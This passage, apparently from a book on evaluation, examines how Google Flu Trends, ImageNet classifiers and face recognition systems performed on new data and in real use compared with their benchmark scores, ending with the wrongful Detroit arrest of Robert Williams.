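Ginsberg and colleagues compared their estimates with the CDC figures, but they didn't report how well someone could do with no search data at all. Flu changes fairly slowly, so an old CDC figure is already a decent guide to the present. The simplest forecast that Lazer and colleagues tried was

flu this week = α + β × flu two weeks ago

with α and β fitted to past data. A fuller version added older CDC figures and the time of year. They also tried a combined model that used the CDC figures, Google's current estimate and Google's recent errors. The table compares the average size of each method's errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, before and after Google changed its model in 2013.

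| Method | Before the 2013 update | The 30 weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Older CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Before the update, old CDC reports alone gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. After it, the two were about equally accurate, although Google still overestimated the peak of the 2013–14 season by about 30%. Combining them gave the best estimates in both periods. With only 30 weeks of national data after the update, the combined model's advantage was not statistically significant nationally, but it was significant across the CDC's regions.

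Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will be the same as last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A regression using only last week's figure did no better than the rule.

Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and that most earlier studies had used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. This is a fair objection to these comparisons, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the first published figures. The rule's average error rose to 0.27, still below Google's 0.42 for the same weeks.

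Castle accepts the result but thinks it shows the value of adaptability rather than simplicity. If the level of flu suddenly shifts, the rule is wrong once and then catches up, while a fixed model can stay wrong for months. She also notes that the rule can't forecast an exponentially growing epidemic, since it always lags.

Google Flu Trends measured the level of flu poorly, but it did contain information about whether flu was rising or falling that earlier CDC reports didn't have. Yang and colleagues checked how well each method followed weekly changes in flu. Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the CDC's changes, against 0.44 for a method that repeated the previous week's figure.

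### Flu estimates from searches after Google Flu Trends

Google eventually accepted much of the criticism. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) announced a model that would learn from CDC reports during the season, as the best outside methods already did. The model ran for one season, and Kandula and Shaman found that it was not much better than the earlier ones. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop running its own site and give the search data to research groups and the CDC. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google said that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy.

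Outside researchers had meanwhile built models that correct themselves. Santillana (2014) proposed one that selected queries automatically and updated every week with new CDC data. Yang and colleagues went further with ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data". It is refitted every week to the previous two years of data, with separate weights for individual queries and past levels of flu. If a query stops tracking flu, its weight falls. The table shows each system's RMSE divided by that of simply repeating last week's figure, so a value above 1 means the system had a larger error than that simple method.

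| Flu season | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

In every season, including the one Google Flu Trends badly overestimated, ARGO was more accurate than simply reusing the previous week's figure. Yang and colleagues tested it on past seasons, so their results deserve some of the caution that Google's early results needed. But for each week's estimate they gave the model only the CDC reports from before that week, and it did about as well with the unrevised reports. They also warn that a sudden change to the search engine could still cause errors, although they expect the model to recover quickly.

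Other studies also support using search data to supplement official figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used. Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of data, which cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates also improved most forecasts of flu up to four weeks ahead.

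Google's researchers have since returned to estimating flu from searches alone, using language models that turn search terms into numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* reports that, on past data, the new system matched or beat existing methods that combine several models. The original system also did very well on past data, so the new one would need to be tested on future flu seasons.

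Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from pandemics* that researchers now argue less about whether search data is useful and more about which searches to include. The team grouped 42 flu-related search terms by how their popularity rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, which Google's first model had missed. This helped separate searches by sick people from searches by worried ones. The team then used the terms to estimate ordinary flu seasons from 2010 to 2019, and models using a selected group of terms did better than models using all 42.

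## ImageNet classifiers on new photographs and in the field

An ImageNet classifier is a program that names the main object in a photograph, such as a teapot or a red fox. In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that their classifier had made fewer errors than a person on the ImageNet test. When other researchers later tried similar programs on new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on photographs from the same source as ImageNet's, and by 40 to 45 points on photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Much of the progress was still real, because the programs that did best on ImageNet usually also did best on the new photographs.

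### The ImageNet test and top-5 error

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, using 1,000 categories. The 2012 contest had about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for checking progress, and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The photographs came from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and online workers checked that each one showed the right object.

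Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "desk" might also include a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories. The contest therefore gave programs five guesses per photograph and counted an error only if all five were wrong:

top-5 error = (photographs where none of the five guesses matches the label) / (all photographs)

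Researchers also report top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a program's single best guess matches the label.

### One person's score as the human baseline

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 secret photographs, using the combined predictions of six neural networks. The human figure was 5.1%. *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015), a post on Microsoft's research blog, announced that a computer had outdone people at the ImageNet task for the first time.

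The 5.1% was the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers behind the contest. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, he describes practising on 500 photographs and then labelling 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. For each photograph he picked five categories from a list of 1,000, with 13 example pictures beside each category. He got 76 wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photographs.

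Russakovsky and colleagues also tested a second person, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258. That person's error rate was 12.0%, and almost half of the mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 258 photographs was 5.8%. If the second person's score had become the human baseline, computers would have "surpassed humans" a year earlier.

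Microsoft's margin over Karpathy was also too small to be strong evidence that its classifier was more accurate. An error rate of 4.94% would be 74 mistakes in 1,500 photographs, two fewer than Karpathy made. In a sample of that size, chance can easily move the error rate by a percentage point in either direction.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet tended to make different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of Karpathy's errors involved fine distinctions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, of which the test has about 120. Another 24% occurred because he hadn't realised the correct category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with colour-filtered photographs and with small or thin objects, which caused 21% of its errors and none of his.

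Kaiming He and colleagues claimed less than the headlines suggested. They wrote that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. Jian Sun, a member of the team, told Eckel that computers were better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart, but less reliable at telling a sheep from a cow.

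### Five trained people against the models of 2020

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a much more thorough comparison. To correct the scoring, three of the researchers first reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 photographs and marked each one right or wrong. They found that 18% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label.

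They then scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and accepts any correct label. By this standard, top-1 accuracy had understated the models' performance, typically by 8.9 points, and top-5 accuracy had overstated it by 7.4. Five guesses can make a hard question trivial. For example, ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that recognizes a turtle can list all five and be certain to include the right one.

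Five people trained for about two months before taking the test. They practised on the animals they found hardest, got help from a dog-show judge, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from a newer collection. The labelling took a median of 36 hours.

On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. All five people beat the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so by this measure the announcement that computers had overtaken people came about five years too early.

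All five had co-written the paper, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to spend so much time on the work. Three had already seen the test photographs while reviewing the models' answers, so they waited six months before training to give themselves time to forget. The two who had never seen the photographs did about as well, scoring 95.7% and 97.3%.

The five people achieved these scores after a lot of practice, and most people would do much worse on ImageNet's 118 breeds of dog. But on the 590 categories of objects, even the least accurate of the five scored 97.0%, against 95.0% for the best model. A person might reasonably have preferred the computer for identifying dogs in 2015, but would have had less reason to prefer it for recognising objects such as cups and nails.

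### A second test set made in the same way

A classifier that has learned to recognise objects should do about as well on a new set of photographs collected in the same way. Recht and colleagues built such a set, ImageNetV2. They took photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace ImageNet's creators had used. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given object. The researchers kept 10,000 photographs, ten for each category, and removed any with wrong labels.

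The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly what the best models had scored five years earlier.

Small choices about which photographs to keep had a surprisingly large effect. The new test set had three versions, based on the share of workers who had selected each photograph. That share averaged 71% for the original ImageNet photographs.

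| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels and used photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest. Accuracy on any one version therefore depends heavily on how the makers chose its photographs.

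Most people use the name ImageNetV2 for the version in the first row. Its photographs could be somewhat harder than the originals even though their measured shares are slightly higher. Each share could come from as few as ten workers. Flickr searches return many poor photographs, and when so few people judge them, a few will look good by luck.

The ImageNetV2 photographs were not noticeably harder for trained people. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, half of the photographs came from ImageNetV2, and each person's accuracy on the two halves differed by no more than one point. All the models were 5 to 8 points less accurate on the ImageNetV2 half, even with the fairer scoring.

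| | Multi-label accuracy on ImageNet | On ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used model | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The least accurate person scored lower than the best model on ImageNet but higher on the new photographs. Comparing them only on ImageNet would have given the wrong ranking for any use that resembled the new photographs.

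### Why the rankings count against adaptive overfitting

Adaptive overfitting should have cost the newest models some of their lead on ImageNetV2, but they kept it, and the rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues list AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, as 64th on both tests, and a later network called ResNet-152 as 21st on both. The model in first place moved to third. A straight line described the relationship well:

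new top-1 accuracy = 1.11 × original top-1 accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Years of competition had produced better classifiers, although they all scored lower on the new test than on the old one.

Recht and colleagues show how this pattern could arise if the new photographs are simply harder. In their simplified account, every photograph has a difficulty and every model has a skill, s. Difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a model's accuracy is

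accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution. Take σ = 1, and suppose the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A model with a skill of 1.5 falls from 86% to 76%, while a model with a skill of 0.5 falls from 64% to 50%. Both get worse, they stay in the same order, and the better model loses less, as happened with the real ones. The researchers offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

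Overfitting from repeated use of the test set could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged.

Models could also have learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, such as which of several objects in a picture they tended to label. ImageNetV2 would be a poor test for this because its makers deliberately copied the labelling procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* describes a more careful set of labels for the original photographs. Recent classifiers had improved substantially less on these labels than on the official ones, so some of the later progress on ImageNet probably came from learning the quirks of its original labels.

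### Household objects in unusual positions

People put photographs on Flickr because they want others to see them, so a chair on Flickr is usually upright, in a suitable room, and seen from a flattering angle. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove these regularities in *ObjectNet* by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. An app assigned each person an object to find and randomly selected one of four kinds of room to take it to, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated block on the phone's screen then showed how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

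The researchers discarded about half of the photographs, many because people who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

Six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these shared categories than they had on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152 identified 29% of the objects correctly on its first guess. It got 60% to 80% of plungers and safety pins right, but under 5% of plates and pitchers. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects.

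Barbu and colleagues traced much of the drop to the three things they had varied. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms for an object, 15 between camera angles, and 20 between rotations. When they counted only the most favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level. The models had apparently relied on typical backgrounds and poses to recognise objects.

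Some of the drop occurs because photographs taken at home often include other objects, and a classifier may name one of those instead. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rose when models were given only the part of the picture containing the object. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original team's results, and 20 to 30 points higher than in the new study's own results for whole pictures. It was still much lower than on ImageNet.

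Retraining on some ObjectNet photographs helped less than one might expect. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight photographs per category, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%. With 64 per category, it reached 50%. A company whose customers take photographs like these could not have fixed the problem with quick retraining.

As with ImageNetV2, models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of shrinking over the six years.

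### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested products that companies were already selling, whereas ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were used to test research models. It used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in 264 homes across 54 countries to show how people live on different incomes. The study covered 117 kinds of household item, after excluding abstract categories such as "most loved item".

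The test covered image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one research model with a top-1 accuracy of 78.8% on ImageNet. People judged whether any of a system's first five answers matched the object, so a system wasn't marked wrong for using a different word.

All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500 (both amounts adjusted for local prices). It was about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. Every system labelled a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal as "food", and Microsoft's also returned "cheese" and "bread".

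DeVries and colleagues think the training photographs are largely to blame. They mapped the photographs in ImageNet and two other large collections, and found few from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia relative to their populations. The makers of such collections also usually use English words to search for photographs. Searching Flickr for a noun in Hindi brought up visibly different pictures from searching for it in English.

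The labels may also explain part of the difference. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by what the family uses it for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a clay pot or a pan that keeps things cool. A system that answered "pot" would be correct about the picture but could still be marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues mention this problem for only a few categories, and it can't explain the result for soap.

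This is the closest of the three tests to deployment, because customers were using the same services at the time. But it doesn't measure how often those customers got wrong answers, which would depend on where they lived and what they photographed. A company with customers mainly in rich countries could have had a low overall error rate and no reason to notice the problem.

### Effective robustness

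A model that scores higher on ImageNet will usually score higher on new photographs as well, so a high score on new photographs doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that takes this into account, called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from the original test

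The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, such as the one Recht and colleagues found. If a model scores 80% on ImageNet, the line predicts a score of 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the model actually scores 74% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 74 − 68.6 = 5.4 points.

Now suppose Model B, invented like Model A, scores 85% on ImageNet and also 74% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 74.2%, so Model B's effective robustness is about zero. Model B is better on the old photographs and equally good on the new ones, yet Model A has the higher effective robustness. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method changes the usual relationship between the two scores, but someone choosing a model to install should look at its accuracy on the kind of photographs it will receive.

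The 2020 paper also warns that higher effective robustness doesn't always come with "relative robustness", which means higher accuracy on the new photographs than the same model gets without the special training. A method can raise effective robustness just by making a model worse on the old test.

The study covered ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames, and few methods lifted models above the line. Training on more data helped some models but not others. Shankar and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a billion Instagram photographs still lost 5.9 points on ImageNetV2.

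### CLIP and the variety of its training data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own text get similar lists, while mismatched pairs get different ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a teapot" and "a photo of a kettle", and picks the closest. CLIP can therefore be tested on ImageNet without having trained on its labelled photographs.

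CLIP lost much less accuracy on new kinds of photographs than earlier models had, and it had high effective robustness. The reason wasn't obvious because CLIP differed from those models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined possible causes, including the amount and variety of training data, the use of text, and the method of matching pictures to text, and concluded that the variety of the data was the main cause.

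The evidence suggests that more training data alone does not lift a model above the usual line relating accuracy on the old photographs to accuracy on the new ones. If researchers train a model on a random part of the same data, its accuracy falls on both sets of photographs, but it stays on the line. Adding more photographs of the same kind should likewise move a model up along the line. To get above it, a model seems to need different kinds of photographs.

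The failures on ObjectNet help explain this. A model that has seen chairs only in tidy dining rooms can use the room to recognize them, but a model that has seen them in garages, shop listings and holiday snaps has to learn more about the chairs themselves. CLIP's success is also partly due to its training data resembling the new photographs. The web contains pictures similar to most of those that researchers put in their tests, but a model trained on it might still do badly on pictures that rarely appear there, such as the inside of a particular factory.

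### Whether better ImageNet scores helped with practical tasks

Few companies need a program that can name 1,000 assorted objects, but many more take a model trained on ImageNet and retrain it on their own pictures. Retraining is a fairer test of ImageNet's usefulness because it lets the model adapt.

Recht and colleagues describe an encouraging early study in which Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets. Models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other datasets too, and the relationship was roughly linear.

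Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt returned to the question in 2023, using pictures collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals caught on automatic wildlife cameras or classifying satellite images. On several of these datasets, a higher ImageNet score did not reliably lead to better results. The most plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that many of the datasets in the earlier one resembled ImageNet, with clear pictures from the web, whereas wildlife cameras produce dark, blurred pictures in which the animal may be half out of the frame.

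A model retrained on pictures from one set of wildlife cameras may do well on those cameras and badly on a new one, because it has learned the scenery around the original cameras. ImageNet can't measure this problem. WILDS, a public collection of datasets, checks for it by training models on data from some cameras, hospitals or years and testing them on data from others. Models generally do worse on the unfamiliar data.

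For some purposes the classifiers of 2015 were already good enough. Eckel reports that Microsoft was applying its team's work to Bing image search and to OneDrive, its online storage service, which could find a customer's photographs of dogs, beaches or whiteboards. Missing one picture of a beach does little harm, since the customer can scroll to find it. DeVries and colleagues mention that companies also built object recognition into aids for people with impaired vision. These users can't easily check the answer, so the same error rate could matter much more.

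### Remaining mistakes and disputed labels

By 2022, models had little room left to improve on the original ImageNet test. The best ones scored above 97% on a multi-label version, according to *When does dough become a bagel?*, a review of their remaining mistakes. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were correct answers missing from the labels, but about 40% were obviously wrong to the people who checked them.

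Researchers have also examined how household objects are labelled. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each Dollar Street photograph two descriptions, one for the object and one for its use. It describes a straw mat that the collection had labelled "bed" as a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping". With both descriptions, a researcher can distinguish a model that fails to recognise the mat from one that recognises it but does not associate it with sleeping.

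## Face recognition: near-perfect test scores and wrongful matches

Face recognition software judges whether photographs show the same person. In 2014 researchers reported that a program had beaten people on the best-known public test, which measured how well programs compare two photographs. By 2015 the best programs were getting more than 99% of its questions right. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition search turned up his old driving licence photograph. Unlike the test, the search compared one poor picture with millions of others, and the police then relied on people to judge the results.

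### Comparing two photographs and searching a gallery

Verification means checking whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification means searching a collection of photographs of known people, called a gallery, for a match to a new photograph.

In both tasks, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the program compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the program reports a match. The program can err by linking photographs of two different people (a false match) or by failing to link two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

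The harm from each kind of error depends on the use. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that someone whose phone doesn't recognise them can try again, while a false match could let a stranger into the phone. In a search for passport fraud, a false match could lead to a false accusation or even deportation.

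Investigators often search without a threshold. The program returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, and someone reviews them. If the person in the picture isn't in the gallery, the program still returns 50 faces, all of them wrong.

### The 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild

The best-known public test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built it from 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, as they describe in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. Researchers had taken the pictures in most earlier collections under controlled conditions, so LFW was much closer to everyday photographs. But the team found the faces with an automatic detector that mostly missed people seen from the side, above or below. The collection also had few pictures taken in very poor light.

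Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) tests verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people, and a program's score is the share of pairs it judges correctly. The people in each non-matching pair were chosen at random, so they often differ in age, sex or hair, which makes many of these pairs easy. A program that can tell a young woman from an old man may still be bad at telling apart two men of the same age.

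The people in LFW were not representative of the public either. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the collection was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. According to the Labeled Faces in the Wild website, it also has very few children or people over 80, and no babies.

Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues later surveyed results on the test in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. They describe programs that scored about 85% in 2009 and just over 90% in 2011. Deep neural networks trained on millions of photographs then raised scores to nearly 100%.

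| Who or what took the test | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|
| People who saw everything except the face | 94.27% |
| DeepFace, from Facebook (2014) | 97.35% |
| People who saw only the face | 97.53% |
| GaussianFace (2014) | 98.52% |
| People who saw the whole picture | 99.2% |
| Megvii's system (2015) | 99.50% |
| FaceNet, from Google (2015) | 99.63% |

*Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) claimed to have beaten people, but it used the human score for tightly cropped faces. People who saw the whole picture still did better than GaussianFace, though the Chinese company Megvii passed their score the next year.

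None of the three human scores measures face recognition alone. Many of the photographs show celebrities, whom participants may already have known, while the rules barred programs from training on anyone in the test. People also got 94% right with the faces hidden, by looking at hair, bodies and backgrounds. These cues would be much less useful at a border crossing, where every traveller stands in front of the same wall.

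By 2015, LFW left little room to measure further improvement. FaceNet disagreed with LFW's labels on only 22 of the 6,000 pairs, and in five of those cases the label was wrong.

### Why 3,000 non-matching pairs are too few

A security system may need a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. LFW has about 3,000 non-matching pairs, so a system with exactly that rate would make 3,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.03 false matches on average. The chance that it would make even one is

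1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 3%

A much worse system, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false matches across the 3,000 pairs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need to run about 300,000 independent non-matching pairs without an error.

Megvii found this problem in its own system. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) describes a test on photographs of Chinese people collected to imitate a real security check. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the system recognised only 66% of the genuine matches, so it would have turned away about a third of the people it should have let through. The company concluded that the system did not meet its customers' requirements.

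The stricter threshold explains part of the drop from 99.5%, and distribution shift probably explains much of the rest. Megvii had trained the system on web pictures of celebrities, whom Zhou and colleagues describe as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful". The security photographs often showed the same person at very different ages. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed.

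Ten people then judged the pairs the system had got wrong, and on average they got 90% of them right. This shows that most of the errors were avoidable, but not that people would have done better overall, because they didn't judge the pairs the system had got right.

### Searching a million faces

Searching a gallery is harder than verification because every face in it is another chance for a false match. Suppose the police search for someone who isn't in the gallery, using a program with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N faces is

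1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

| Faces in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A false match rate that seems excellent for unlocking a phone makes a false match almost certain in a search of a million faces. To reduce the chance of a false match in that search to 1%, the program would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million.

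Real comparisons aren't fully independent. If a gallery contains one of a suspect's brothers, it may well contain another, and both may look like the suspect. The average of ten false matches doesn't depend on independence, but it does assume that the program compares the suspect's face separately with every face in the gallery. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page on differences between groups, notes that some programs don't search this way. For those programs, only a test on a real gallery can give the error rate.

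Even when the right person is in the gallery, the program has to rank that person above the lookalikes. Learned-Miller and colleagues imagine a system that is 99% accurate at verification and controls entry to an office with 901 employees. When an employee arrives, the system should match the right person, but it will also match about 1% of the other 900, or nine people. If it then picks the right person from these ten matches half the time, it is only 50% accurate at identification.

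LFW's creators eventually warned on its website that it is very difficult to use a system's verification performance to predict its search performance. They said they had published the collection to help researchers, and that it was too small for vetting commercial products before deployment.

### Gender Shades and what it tested

Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades greatly influenced the public debate about race and face recognition, but it tested gender classification, not face recognition. A gender classification program labels the person in a single photograph male or female, without comparing the face with any other or identifying the person.

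The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale, and the researchers counted the lightest three types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (under its Face++ brand) on the portraits.

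| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Each company could have quoted an overall accuracy of around 90% even though its product misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Researchers later found large racial differences in speech recognition accuracy too.

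Poor photographs don't seem to explain the result. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied widely. They found much the same pattern. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

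Grother and colleagues complain that people have widely cited this kind of study as evidence against face recognition. The complaint is fair, since a program could be bad at guessing someone's sex but good at telling whether two pictures show the same person. Face recognition may still work better for some people than for others, though, and Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves called for similar tests of verification and identification.

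### NIST's 2019 study of false matches

NIST runs those tests on software submitted by companies and universities, using photographs that the developers never see. For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and US police mugshots, so they were much closer to real use than LFW's news pictures.

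False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

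Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the differences between groups come at least partly from the photographs developers use for training, rather than from some groups being inherently harder to tell apart.

False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor of under three, and the groups with the highest rates were not always the same. In mugshots, White and Black people had the lowest rates. In the poorer photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have the highest. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, because police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of all races well.

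In the mugshots, the algorithms were relatively good at recognising two pictures of the same Black person, but they too often matched pictures of two different Black people, which is the error that matters for someone the police wrongly suspect. It is therefore misleading to say simply that face recognition "doesn't work" on Black faces.

A user can't fix the differences between groups by choosing a single threshold, since a threshold strict enough for one group may be too loose for another. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare groups at the same false match rate. These studies in effect give each group its own threshold, which real systems almost never do, and so hide the largest differences.

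The algorithms also differed greatly. The most accurate made far fewer errors of both kinds, and a few of the best search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reports that in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, Black women had higher false match rates with some algorithms but not all, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

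### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded him in poor light, wearing a baseball cap and not looking at the camera.

The Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search a database of about 49 million photographs, including mugshots and driving licences. According to a 2024 report in the New York Times, the search returned 243 candidates, and an old licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth. The person running the search judged him the best match and sent his name to the Detroit police. The accompanying document warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

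A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the theft only on video, and she picked out Williams. The police arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow from a face recognition search.

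The software did rank an innocent man highly, but a search that returns 243 candidates will include at least 242 wrong ones unless the database has several pictures of the thief. Nobody has established that the thief was in the database. If he wasn't, even a perfect algorithm could only have returned innocent people who looked like him.

The picture was also poorly suited to face recognition. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that very low-resolution pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones, because the program gives high similarity scores to faces of different people. Both kinds of error also increase as the head turns away from the camera.

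The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to. Williams was in it because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor had seen that man only in the video. She was likely to pick whoever looked most like him, whether or not that person had been in the shop. A witness to the theft or a check on where Williams had been that day could have provided independent evidence.

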